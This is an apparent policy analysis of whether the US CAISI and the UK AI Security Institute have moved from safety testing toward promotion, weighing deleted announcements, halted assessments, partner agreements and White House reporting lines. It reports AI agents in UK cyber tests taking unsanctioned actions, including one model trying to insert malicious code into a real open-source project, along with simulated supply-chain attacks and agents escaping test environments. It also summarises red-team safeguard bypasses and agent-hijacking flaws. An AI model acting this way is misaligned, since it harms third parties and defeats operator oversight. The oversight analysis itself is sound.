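The British reports on American models are often unflattering. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that a review of 122 test runs with seven models found 19 actions that went beyond the assigned task. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The models had internet access, and the testers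 had switched off the filters against cyber misuse, so ordinary users wouldn't have faced quite the same behaviour. A month later, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

Such reports are less politically risky in Britain than in the United States because Britain has no leading AI company of its own that they could embarrass. But they show that a government body can publish them and still get access to the next model.

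### Which dangers the publications cover

The codes don't show whether a body has dropped a subject. A center could keep publishing evaluations but change their subject from dangerous capabilities to politics, so an observer should also record the subject of each document.

| Subject | US center before June 2025 | US center since | UK institute since its change of name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
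| Misuse | Guidelines for developers | Cyber and biological safeguards in GLM-5.2 | Cyber-attacks, biology, fraud, child abuse material |
| Loss of control | Not the main subject of any listed item | Practices for agents that act without instruction | Sabotage, self-copying, escape from test environments |
| Bias | None identified | Political censorship only | Sycophancy, political information and persuasion, but not discrimination |
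| Foreign influence | None identified | DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking | None identified |

Loss of control is the most reassuring row for the US center. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices from autumn 2026 for responding when AI agents undermine their operators' controls. They include shutting down undesired behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. A center that had turned to promotion would be unlikely to publish advice on what to do when American companies' agents escape their limits.

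Foreign influence is the clearest addition, but it seems to have faded. The DeepSeek evaluation measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the center used "politically sensitive questions" for this. The center also found Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The 2026 evaluations of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 have no section on censorship, although the center's mission page still lists the task. If the center were converting to political work, this subject should have grown.

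Neither body's recent publications address bias, meaning unfair treatment of social groups. For the British body, this matches what Kyle had told Parliament. The US center's early list also omits the subject, so its absence now is not evidence of a change.

### Credits in system cards

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests and known risks. Companies sometimes credit outside testers in the card, which gives observers a record of the testing that the testing body didn't write.

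In 2025 developers credited both bodies for their work. The law firm Burges Salmon summarizes Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of working with the two governments. Both bodies attacked the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude models and found several ways around them, which led Anthropic to change its design. The US center found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. The center combined them with agent hijacking to make the attack work about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

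AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* dates these disclosures to 13 September 2025, less than three weeks before the DeepSeek release. So the center was helping to expose flaws in American products in the same month that Lutnick declared American AI dominant, though these discoveries were announced less prominently.

By mid-2026 the pattern had changed. Transformer reports that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US center. This is fairly strong evidence that the center had less visible influence on those releases, because neither company has an obvious reason to hide a useful government finding.

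It is weaker evidence that the center had stopped testing American models. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which the center had tested with some safeguards turned off. On ExploitBench, a test of the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Companies don't normally give the public versions without those safeguards, so the center evidently still had special access. A coder who recorded only the title would miss these results on the most dangerous capabilities of American models.

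The British institute's larger staff may explain much of the difference in credits. The center may also focus on measuring capabilities, which produces a score in a government file, while the institute focuses on attacking safeguards, which produces a list of flaws that the company can fix and mention. Companies also decide whom to credit. This indicator would therefore be better if it recorded the type of test as well as the number of credits, starting with the 2024 cards.

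### What a count leaves out

A count of documents gives each one equal weight. The GLM-5.2 assessment runs to 21 pages and includes tests that the center built itself, while a short meeting notice may take one person a day and a research paper can take a year. An observer can partly correct for this by recording the number of models, benchmarks and authors for each item, but that can change the result unexpectedly. If the unit is a tested model rather than a document, the DeepSeek evaluation counts as mostly about American AI, because it covers four American models and three Chinese ones.

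Private testing is a much bigger problem. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* puts the center's May 2026 total at more than 40 evaluations, directly after describing the center's agreements with developers, which suggests that most or all of them were of American models. At that point the center had published three evaluations of American models and three of Chinese ones. If all 40 were of American models and the three Chinese evaluations were additional, American models made up 93% of the center's evaluations but only half of its published ones.

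Some of this secrecy is legitimate. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards, some of the models are unreleased, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. A detailed public report could help an attacker or reveal a company's plans. The regulatory news service MLex reports that the British institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by its first trends report in December 2025, but had named only five in blog posts about specific evaluations.

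The mix of publications is therefore better evidence of what the government wants people to read than of how the center's testers spend their time. Because the center works mostly in private, an official running total of evaluations, split between domestic and foreign models, would be more informative than any classification of its press releases. The center has already published a total, so adding the split would not reveal any company's secrets.

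## What the body stops publishing

The Commerce Department published an announcement that gave the center's total as more than 40 evaluations, then deleted it within a week. A month later, White House officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Both events look suspicious, but missing publications are hard to use as evidence. An observer has to show that something is missing and then work out why, with little help from the officials who know the reason.

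### How to show that something is missing

Officials can finish a report and never release it, take down a page that was already public, or end a regular series, which is the hardest of the three to prove.

The center's nearest thing to a series is its assessments of Chinese models. It published five between 30 September 2025 and 23 July 2026, or one every 74 days on average. If they came out at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none for t days would be

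P(no assessment for t days) = e^(−t/74)

When the press reported the halt on 9 June, the latest assessment was 39 days old. Even without a halt, a gap that long has a 59% chance of occurring, so nobody could have detected the instruction to halt from the website. By 15 November, 115 days had passed since the July assessment, and a gap of that length still had a 21% chance of occurring without a halt. If no further assessment appeared, the chance would not fall below 5% until early March 2027.

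The formula is crude, because the center tests models when companies release them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, for example, reports that the center tested that model in the month of its release. A better method is to list the major Chinese releases in advance and count how many the center does not assess. Three or four missed in a row would be a stronger signal than a long gap between publications.

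To prove that someone has removed a page, an observer needs a dated copy, a record of the error that replaced it, and a check that the page hasn't moved. Automatic alerts can help, but someone has to read them. Capitol Releases' *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), an archived copy of a senator's press release, carries a notice that his office edited the text after publication. But the change it shows appears to be a teaser for another news item at the bottom of the page, which would change whenever the office published something new.

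### The unreleased red-teaming study

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to make AI systems fail, which is called red-teaming. NIST organised the exercise with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, but NIST never released the results.

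Wired published the original investigation in August 2025. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, a participant then confirmed its central finding, that the group's written report on the weaknesses it found and the attacks it used was never published. First-hand testimony is especially useful here because web archives have no record of a report that was never posted.

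The reason the report wasn't published is much less certain. The Decoder relays reports of political pressure, while the participant mentions only that it was January 2025 and leaves readers to infer the reason. Trump took office on 20 January, so either administration could have made the decision. Outgoing officials may have shelved the report to avoid a quarrel with their successors, or the successors may have blocked it.

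The case is also only indirect evidence about the center, because the exercise belonged to a different NIST program, ARIA. If the new administration did block the report, it apparently didn't object to red-teaming itself, since The Decoder notes that later federal guidelines call for the same kind of testing. I would count the case as evidence that NIST's publications are vulnerable to politics, but as very little evidence that the center's mission has changed.

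### The deleted announcement

The deletion in May 2026 is much better documented. MLex's *US CAISI enters pre-deployment agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI* (2026) recorded the center's announcement of new testing agreements at 12:48 GMT on 5 May. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link led to an error message by the afternoon of Monday 11 May. It later redirected to the center's site.

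The redirect makes the deletion harder to notice. Anyone who follows an old link reaches a working page with no sign that anything is gone, and software that checks for broken links probably won't flag the link.

NIST's news lists make an innocent change of address unlikely. The center's list, in a copy from 4 June, has the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation of 1 May as its newest item. The general AI list from November includes that evaluation and the consortium's change of name later in May, but not the announcement that came between them. Two other agreements, with the nonprofit OpenMined and with the General Services Administration, are still on both lists. Officials therefore seem to have objected to this announcement in particular. (Absence from a list isn't enough by itself, because the general list also omits the GLM-5.2 assessment, which nobody is known to have withdrawn.)

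Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters. Four weeks later, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed people who said White House officials had told the center to remove the announcement while the administration completed an executive order on AI. None of these accounts reports that the agreements themselves ended.

### The June instruction

The same Journal story, published on 9 June, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing model assessments while they put the new order into effect. Hindustan Times reprinted the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It again cited anonymous people familiar with the matter. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying that the whole administration was working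 closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

Trump had signed the order, number 14409, on 2 June. Budd (2026), a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, summarizes the relevant parts:

- The Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA must set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models.
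- The same agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- The NSA director decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers.

The center has no role in these provisions as Budd describes them. He mentions the reports of a halt but doesn't attribute the halt to the order's text, so officials carrying out the order probably made that decision separately.

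It's unclear when that reason for the halt would expire. In early August, MeriTalk relayed an Axios report that the White House had met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework. The administration had not said publicly what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order also requires agencies to maintain the classified process after they create it, so "while the order is implemented" could mean a few months or an indefinite period.

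### What still came out

Two news reports about what the center stopped publishing are not quite accurate. In July Transformer reported that the administration had stopped the center from publishing its assessments, and in November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

| Date | Publication | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 July 2026 or soon after | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Evaluation of a Chinese model, with scores for American ones |
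| 23 July, updated 12 August | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Evaluation of a Chinese model |
| Between 29 September and 15 November | Practices for incident readiness and response | Guidance |
| 24 November | Draft on measuring uplift | Guidance, for public comment |

The Kimi K3 assessment is the most surprising item because it covers cyber capabilities, which the order moved into a classified process. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after China's Moonshot AI released the model. The two institutes had K3 attack a simulated company network in a 32-step sequence that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly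 defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to do so.

The center published this substantial and fairly alarming finding six weeks after the press reported the halt. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, lifted the instruction for a time, or started approving each report separately. Budd may have had some influence. On 26 June he asked them to let the center publish "to the extent possible" and praised its reports on Chinese models in particular, but the timing is the only evidence that he influenced them.

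The incident guidance is weaker evidence that the center had resumed publishing. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) had presented the center's and NIST's early thinking on the subject on 14 May, before the halt, and described the work as a task from the AI Action Plan. The guidance shows that a project already under way could still reach the public under the center's new name. It contains no test results, which officials had reportedly told the center to withhold.

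The headlines were too broad. The center continued to publish guidance and released two assessments of Chinese models after the reported halt. As of mid-November, NIST's AI news list included no later assessment of any model. The center had published no evaluation devoted to an American model since the halt, but it hadn't published one in the year before the halt either.

In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The V4 Pro evaluation had already omitted them on 1 May, five weeks before the halt became public, so the June instruction can't be the original cause. For K3, the hosting arrangements limited the center to a selection of cyber tests. The AI Action Plan also calls for such findings only "as appropriate", so officials can easily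 defend leaving them out.

### What Congress asked and what it heard

The Associated Press dates the questions from Congress to August, but Budd's letter came more than a month earlier. Its tone was fairly gentle. Budd supported the NSA's role and asked officials to let the center work alongside it.

In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026) asked for the specific justification for removing the announcement and blocking the assessments, and set a deadline of 1 September. He also cited the K3 assessment from NIST's own website while asking why the center could not publish, which shows how confusing the halt had become.

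Commerce does not appear to have answered him in public. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) suggests that this silence is weak evidence about the center. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote in October that Commerce had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. The silence would be more suspicious if the department usually replied. The White House also didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center in November.

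### Four explanations

Secrecy, rivalry between offices, protection of American companies and a lack of staff could each produce a silence, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Internal testing | What Congress hears | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy | Continues, more of it classified | Full results in closed briefings | Resumes for less sensitive findings |
| Rivalry | Continues, or moves to the office that wins | Whatever the winning office chooses to share | Resumes once the dispute ends, perhaps under another office's name |
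| Protection of industry | Continues, but avoids awkward questions | Little about American models, even in private | Resumes for foreign models only |
| Lack of staff | Shrinks | Few and superficial briefings | Resumes slowly as the center hires |

The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold results on American models tested without their safeguards. The K3 assessment is weaker evidence against this than it first seems, because Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model, so there was little to hide and good reason to warn people. But the need for secrecy is a poor explanation for deleting the May announcement, which described no weakness in any system.

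The Pentagon offered a similar reason in 2026 when its independent weapons-testing office took its reports off the public internet. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) relays an official's claim that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. Critics were sceptical, partly because the department had already cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%. People with a Defense Department access card can still read the reports. If the need for secrecy explains why the center isn't publishing its assessments, at least members of Congress and staff with security clearances should still be able to read them.

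Rivalry fits the events of May and June best. According to the Journal, some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. A national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the center. Rivalry also explains the deleted announcement, which had presented the center as the government's main contact for AI companies just as other offices were trying to take over part of that role. But the sources may have belonged to one of the competing camps, which would have given them reason to describe a policy disagreement as a power struggle.

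If officials wanted to protect American companies, the center would have turned to promotion in the sense that matters most here. Critics told the Associated Press that they feared officials might alter or mute its findings for the industry's benefit. Both July assessments were of Chinese models, which fits that concern. However, the center had already followed that pattern for a year, and the GLM-5.2 assessment included results for named American models with their safeguards off. Deleting a notice that three companies had agreed to government testing doesn't obviously help those companies. OpenAI had also lobbied officials to preserve the center's power. That doesn't rule out protection, since a company can want a capable government tester and still prefer that it keep the results private.

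Lack of staff can't explain the instruction or the deletion, because neither saved the center any work, but it could explain the lack of known assessments in the autumn. Commerce confirmed on 20 July that the center's director had resigned, and the last known assessment came out three days later. The halt in June and the gap after July may therefore have different causes, and counting them as one halt would hide that.

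Reports about internal testing mostly count against the staffing explanation for the summer. The Journal's sources said in June that the center was still evaluating models and working with other agencies, and Transformer's sources said much the same in July. Both July assessments also required recent testing. Nobody has given a similar account of the autumn.

Congress may be a better source than the website from now on. A shortage of briefings would be ambiguous, though. IFP, a think tank, argues that policymakers already get few briefings on AI because the government lacks experts, and that those they get are general and sanitized. A refusal to share results would be more informative. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration about its limits on access to advanced models, a related matter. According to MeriTalk, they requested an unclassified answer "with a classified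 annex if necessary". Officials could answer Khanna the same way. If they refused to show the center's results on American models even to members cleared to see them, a need for secrecy would no longer be a good explanation, and a wish to protect industry would become considerably more likely.

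## Partners and reporting lines

Five AI companies have publicly agreed to let the US center test their models before release, up from two in 2024. Over the same period, White House officials gained more control over the center. The agreements suggest the center is still a testing body, but outsiders know much less about who directs its work and who can withhold the results.

### How to read a partner list

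A testing body and a promotion agency would both want to work with OpenAI and Google, so an observer can learn little about a body's mission from its partners' names alone. For each partner, the observer should record what it contributes, what it gets in return, and what the agreement lets the body do. A company takes a risk when it hands over an unreleased model for testing, but not when it gets introductions to foreign buyers.

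Comparing full membership lists from two dates also helps, because the total doesn't show who joined and who left. Suppose a group has 280 members, including 120 companies (these figures are invented). Over two years, 50 companies join and 10 leave, while 10 universities and nonprofits join and 30 leave. The total rises only to 300, but companies go from 43% to 53% of members. Departures still need explaining, since a university may leave because it objects to a new purpose or because the one professor who attended has retired.

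A partner can also stay while its agreement changes, as happened with both companies that first agreed to let the US center test their models.

### The testing agreements

The center signed its first agreements with AI companies in August 2024. These were memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*), and they were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The center had renegotiated both by May 2026, when it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*).

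The agreements themselves are not public, so this comparison relies on the two announcements.

| Term | August 2024 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Research on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce the risks | Assessment of capabilities, national security risks and international competition; better AI security |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
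| Setting | Not stated | Classified settings possible |
| Feedback | To the companies, in collaboration with the UK institute | To a group of experts from across government, and to support voluntary improvements by companies |
| Publication | Not stated | Not stated |

The 2024 announcement doesn't mention national security, and the 2026 one doesn't use the word "safety". This change follows from the mission Lutnick gave the center in June 2025, so it shouldn't count as a separate sign of conversion. The line about international competition fits promotion best, although measuring how far ahead a country's models are requires much the same tests as measuring how dangerous they are.

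A center's access to models is better evidence of its mission than its stated purpose. A center that only wanted to promote American AI would have little use for models without safeguards, or for classified facilities to test them in. Still, the table doesn't prove that access improved, because companies may also have supplied such models under the 2024 agreements.

The companies' willingness to cooperate is only partly reassuring. OpenAI publicly called for the center to get more resources and responsibilities in June 2026. At the time, according to Hindustan Times, analysts thought companies might worry that national security officials would slow down their releases. A company could therefore support the center because its tests are good or because it expects national security officials to be stricter.

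The missing publication terms are the biggest gap. Without them, an observer can't tell whether a company can review, delay or veto a report before it comes out. The center's GLM-5.2 assessment gives a partial answer. It included scores for American models with some safeguards off, so either the renegotiated agreements allow some publication or the companies consented. But those scores mostly showed how capable the American models were, and a company might react differently to a report on how easily its safeguards fail.

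Two omissions from the 2026 announcement could be mistaken for signs of mission conversion. The announcement doesn't mention the UK institute, but the center and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that July, so the omission doesn't show that their partnership had ended. Meta isn't among the five companies, but it may have refused, or the center may not have asked, and neither would reveal much about the center's purpose.

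A change in what companies get from the agreements would be a more useful warning sign. If companies began to quote the center's tests in their advertising with its permission, or if the center offered them a seal of approval for foreign buyers, testing would have become part of selling their products.

### The consortium's terms

The consortium attached to the center has far more members, and its terms are easier to follow because NIST has published several versions. The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), invited organisations to help develop ways of measuring "safe and trustworthy" AI. The consortium launched in February 2024 with 200 members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to AIwire (2024).

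| Date | Change in terms |
| --- | --- |
| November 2023 | NIST lists 17 areas of expertise that members may contribute |
| March 2025 | NIST drops safety, responsibility and fairness from the list, along with work on tracing and labelling AI-made content, and adds a request to reduce "ideological bias" |
| May 2026 | NIST changes the name and purpose, and asks existing members to sign an amendment |
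| October 2026 | The list has 11 areas of expertise |

The March 2025 change is the most interesting for detection because it came almost three months before "Safety" was removed from the center's name. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* reports that the new agreement justified the request partly on grounds of "economic competitiveness". Partners therefore saw evidence of the new priorities before the public did. An observer with contacts among the members may learn more from the next amendment than from the center's website.

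By October 2026, NIST had dropped seven of the 17 original areas: safety, responsible AI, fairness, trustworthy AI, red-teaming, cooperation between humans and AI, and methods that combine social and technical research. It had kept testing and evaluation and added security vulnerabilities, which probably covers some of the red-teaming.

Some of the work came back under other headings. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice, lists authentication of digital content among the new focus areas, which is close to what NIST had reportedly removed a year earlier. Anyone who in March 2025 had recorded the task as permanently gone would have had to correct that entry.

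The group's legal basis changed more clearly than its work. In 2023 NIST cited its own framework for managing AI risks and President Biden's executive order on safe AI. The new notice (NIST, 2026) cites a 2020 law on AI research, President Trump's order on removing barriers to American leadership, and his AI Action Plan. The group now exists partly to carry out Trump's order, including for members that joined to support Biden's.

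So far, there is little sign that one type of member dominates the consortium. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* mentions state and local governments, nonprofits and large technology companies in 2026. NIST also encourages foreign organisations to apply, which is slightly odd because the group is supposed to promote American technology. Comparing the membership list from before the amendment with one from 2027 will be more informative, because members will have had time to sign or leave.

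That comparison may miss the consortium's most sensitive work. According to PolicyRisk, NIST may set up separate groups for national security research, and it alone would decide which members could join them. A nonprofit could stay on the public list without seeing any of that research.

The consortium's members have also become less useful as sources on its work. In 2023 NIST promised that this work would be "open and transparent", but it now holds members to its fixed text and wants to see their opinion articles before publication. It warns of "appropriate action" against members who go further. A member that thought the consortium had turned to promotion could hardly say so before leaving, and perhaps not afterwards either.

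The fixed text contains one safeguard against promotion, a statement that NIST does not endorse any product or service used in the consortium. Dropping that statement from a later version would be a stronger signal of mission conversion than another change of name.

### The British institute's partners

When Peter Kyle renamed the British institute in February 2025, he told Parliament that it would work with several defence and security bodies.

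| Partner | Field | What the partnership is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | Military science | Research on serious security risks |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | Security of AI | Research on serious security risks |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Cyber-security | Expertise for the institute to build on |
| Home Office | Policing and crime | A joint team on criminal misuse |
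| AI companies | Model development | Tests of new capabilities and risks |
| US center | Model testing | Shared research and joint tests |

Like the director from GCHQ, partners from the security services fit the institute's original work and don't by themselves indicate conversion. The Home Office partnership deserves closer attention because a joint team gives another department some influence over the institute's research. If that team grew while the teams studying how to control AI systems shrank, the institute would be moving towards police work.

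The institute's research partners, such as those in the contest to hijack AI agents, are evidence against mission conversion. According to UK Parliament's record of his statement, Kyle also promised to share the institute's research with Britain's allies, which would be harder if most of it became police or intelligence work done in secret. Transformer reports that the institute also contributes to regulation elsewhere in government, although it has no regulatory powers of its own.

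The British government's partnership with Anthropic, announced at the same time, doesn't belong on the institute's list. McKay reports in *UK Rebrands AI Safety Institute to Focus on National Security Risks* that the government and Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding on using AI in public services and research. The memorandum named no specific projects, but they planned to explore how Anthropic's Claude could improve government services and support economic modelling.

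This is adoption work, but the government made the agreement, and the institute kept its task of testing models. A reader who attributed the adoption work to the institute could easily conclude that it had started promoting a company it was supposed to test. The agreement and the institute's testing should therefore be recorded separately, as should the US center and the Commerce Department's sales office for AI companies.

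There is still a possible conflict of interest, because a government that relies on Claude for public services has a reason to dislike bad news about Claude. But the institute included Claude models in its August 2026 disclosure of unsanctioned actions, which is a good reason to think the memorandum has not softened the institute's work so far.

### Who directs the US center

The sources seem to disagree about whether the US center is part of NIST. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department", which suggests that it sits beside NIST. But the same story says the acting director heads the center's "parent institute", which is NIST. NIST and Transformer both place the center inside NIST, which is almost certainly right. Lawmakers have discussed moving it to another part of Commerce or another department,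 and the House bill that would establish the center in law calls for a study of some of these options.

Its place on the organisation chart has therefore not changed since 2023. The people with a say in its work have.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Lutnick announces that the center will stay in NIST and work with other agencies, including the White House science office |
| About April 2026 | Lutnick invites the head of that office, Michael Kratsios, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to help manage the center |
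| 4 October 2026 | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy |
| 12 October 2026 | The Information reports a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross |
| 8 November 2026 | The Associated Press reports that the administration has asked some of the center's officials to report informally to a White House office |

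The science office's role changed the most. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists it among the center's partners in June 2025, alongside the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Less than a year later, its director had at least been invited to help run the center. Comparing partner lists from 2025 and 2026 would not reveal this change, because the office would appear on both.

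The October and November reports may describe the same arrangement at different stages, but they don't quite match. The Information cited a White House official and described a move by three people. The Associated Press cited two former officials and described a request to report informally, without naming the office. Neither report shows that anyone has physically moved or changed employer.

Informal reporting is hard to detect because it leaves few traces. NIST would still pay the staff, and the center would still appear on NIST's website. An observer could look instead at who presents the center's results to Congress, who answers questions about its publications, and whose approval it needs to release a report.

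The new task force adds another possible line of authority. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, its leaders include the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, none of whom comes from Commerce. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Trump's announcement, as CBS News describes it, did not place the center under them.

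### The decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

Two disputes in 2026 show that the center had little influence before the reported move. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that the center was only peripherally involved in both cases.

The Commerce Department formally made the decision in the Anthropic case. The center's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the technology could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. According to Transformer, the outcome depended much more on a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, the former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. Politico named seven officials in the first discussions, none of them from the center or NIST.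 Fall had technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday.

This is good evidence that the center was weak, but it is almost no evidence about its mission. No law requires officials or companies to follow the center's advice, so they could ignore it as easily whether or not it had been converted. If anything, an administration that had turned the center into an advocate for American AI might have used its findings to argue for reopening access. Instead, the Treasury secretary and the chief of staff pressured Commerce themselves.

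The episode is more useful as a baseline for later disputes. The center was reportedly going to play a "crucial" role in the administration's voluntary standards for AI models, and CNA's October report describes it as part of the framework for testing models before release. If the center does play that role, its results should matter more in the next dispute than they did in these two.

### Control or influence

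A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI. This reason is plausible given how the Anthropic dispute went, because people who understand the tests can't help much if they arrive after the argument is over. The Associated Press also found people who thought closer contact with Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

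Critics who fear altered or muted findings see the same closeness as a loss of independence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice worried more about secrecy, because the administration increasingly treats AI model safety as a national security matter. The government center has already lost some freedom to publish. Cairncross, one of the two men its staff were supposed to report to, was reportedly among the White House officials who restricted its publishing.

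Both readings can be true. The White House could double the center's budget and also decide which of its findings anyone sees, so more money would not settle the question.

| What to watch | Loss of independence | More influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft reports | White House officials change the findings | Officials receive findings that the testers have already settled |
| Choice of tests | Officials cancel tests that might embarrass American companies | Officials request more tests, including of American models |
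| Next dispute over access | Officials ignore the results or cite only the convenient ones | Officials base their decision on the results and explain how |
| Budget | Could rise or fall | Rises, with the center's staff deciding which tests to run |

Changes to draft reports would be the best evidence, but outsiders would probably learn of them only from a leak or testimony. The next dispute over access will be easier to observe, since reporters will cover it and companies will have reasons to talk.

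The British case shows that a testing body can be close to political power and remain independent. Transformer notes that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes unflattering reports about leading companies. But Leung is a scientist advising a politician. In the American arrangement, "report to" could mean the same thing, or it could mean that politicians mainly give instructions to scientists.

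The administration's plans leave the center's role open. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, says the government won't simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work. The center would be an obvious choice to verify that work independently. But Kupor also suggested that private auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to check compliance, which might leave the center with little to do.

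For now, the reporting line should barely change an observer's estimate of whether a center has been converted. Suppose 50% of converted centers and 40% of unconverted ones would come under closer White House supervision in a year when AI agents had attacked real companies (both figures are guesses). The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, which raises a starting estimate of 30% to 35%. Credible testimony that officials had removed a finding to protect a company would be much stronger evidence. If such testimony emerged at 20% of converted centers and 1% of unconverted ones, it would raise the same 30% to about 90%.

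A personnel change in November may soon provide better evidence. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, will succeed Cairncross. If the center's assessments reappear under Davies, the restrictions probably had a lot to do with Cairncross and his rivalry with other officials. If she keeps both the restrictions and the informal reporting, they are more likely to be settled White House policy.

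## How the same signals behaved in earlier agencies

It is too early to tell whether the US center or the UK institute has changed its mission for good, so neither case can show which signals are reliable. Older agencies are more useful because their later history is on record. In the cases below, a new head usually came first, and any new wording followed within weeks. Changes in the work were less predictable. At one agency the work changed within a month, but at another it increased at first and did not decline for most of a year.

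### Appointments and output in seven agencies

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied seven US agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years. They tested whether regular counts of each agency's output shifted after new appointments, budget changes, new laws, signals from Congress and reorganisations. All seven agencies responded to at least some of these, and appointments mattered most.

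All seven agencies responded to political pressure, but seven is a small sample. If only 65% of agencies responded to such pressure, the chance of all seven responding would be 0.65^7, or about 5%. A response also isn't necessarily a mission conversion, since an agency that carries out a new law is responding to politicians too. Most agencies get a new head when the White House changes party, so an appointment is a good reason to start watching an agency but weak evidence of a new mission.

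*What Do We Do With Applied Research?* (Waterman and Wood, 1992) examines in detail the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which decided which companies could carry goods by truck between states. A 1935 law required the ICC to protect existing companies from too much competition. President Carter's appointees made it easier for new companies to get an operating certificate, and on 1 July 1980 Carter signed a law confirming the change. Ronald Reagan campaigned as a deregulator, but the truckers' union, which opposed deregulation, had endorsed him. On 16 June 1981 he appointed Reese Taylor, who reputedly had close ties to the union, as ICC chairman.

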